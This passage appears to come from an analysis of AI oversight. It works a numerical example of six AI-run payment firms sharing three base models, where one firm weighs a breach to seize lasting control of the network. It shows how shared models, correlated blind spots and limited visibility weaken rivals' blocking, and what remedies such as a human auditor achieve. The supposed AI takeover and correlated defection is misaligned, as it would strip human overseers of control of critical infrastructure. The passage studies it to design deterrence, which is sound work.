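Suppose six AI-run firms handle a country's payments. Firms A, B and C use base model X, D and E use Y, and F uses Z. Firm A is considering a breach that would give it lasting control of the payment network. As in the earlier example, honest business is worth 100 in total to each firm, and a firm whose breach is blocked keeps 20. An assessor first assumes that each of A's five rivals would independently block 60% of such breaches, then learns the facts in the table one at a time.

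| What the assessor knows | Chance that somebody blocks the breach | Largest prize deterred |
|---|---|---|
| There are five rivals | 99% | 7,800 |
| B and C share A's model, so A can choose a breach they would miss | 94% | 1,270 |
| D and E always miss the same breaches | 84% | 520 |
| F cannot see the network's traffic | 60% | 220 |
| Y learned from X, and catches only 30% of the breaches that X misses | 30% | 134 |

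A list of vendors would fill in only part of the second row. The assessor would need a lineage record and a joint test for the third and fifth rows. The fourth row would require a map of which firms can see and stop a transfer.

Giving F access to the traffic would raise the chance of blocking the breach from 30% to 72%, enough to deter A from attempting it for a prize of up to about 310. An independent human auditor who blocked half of all such breaches would raise the chance to 65% and deter A for a prize of up to about 250. If neither were possible, splitting control of the network so that the prize was worth no more than 130 would remove A's reason to try.

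The assessor also has to consider whether all six firms might defect in the same year. Suppose that each firm has a 5% chance of defecting in a given year, and that a fifth of this risk comes from its base model. If all six firms used one model, the probability that they all defect in the same year would be about 0.01. With three unrelated models, it would be about 0.000006. But if the three models learned from the same flawed data, so that a fifth of the risk from each model affects all three at once, the probability would be about 0.002, more than 300 times higher than with unrelated models. An assessor who knew only that the firms used three different models could not tell which of the last two figures was closer to the truth.
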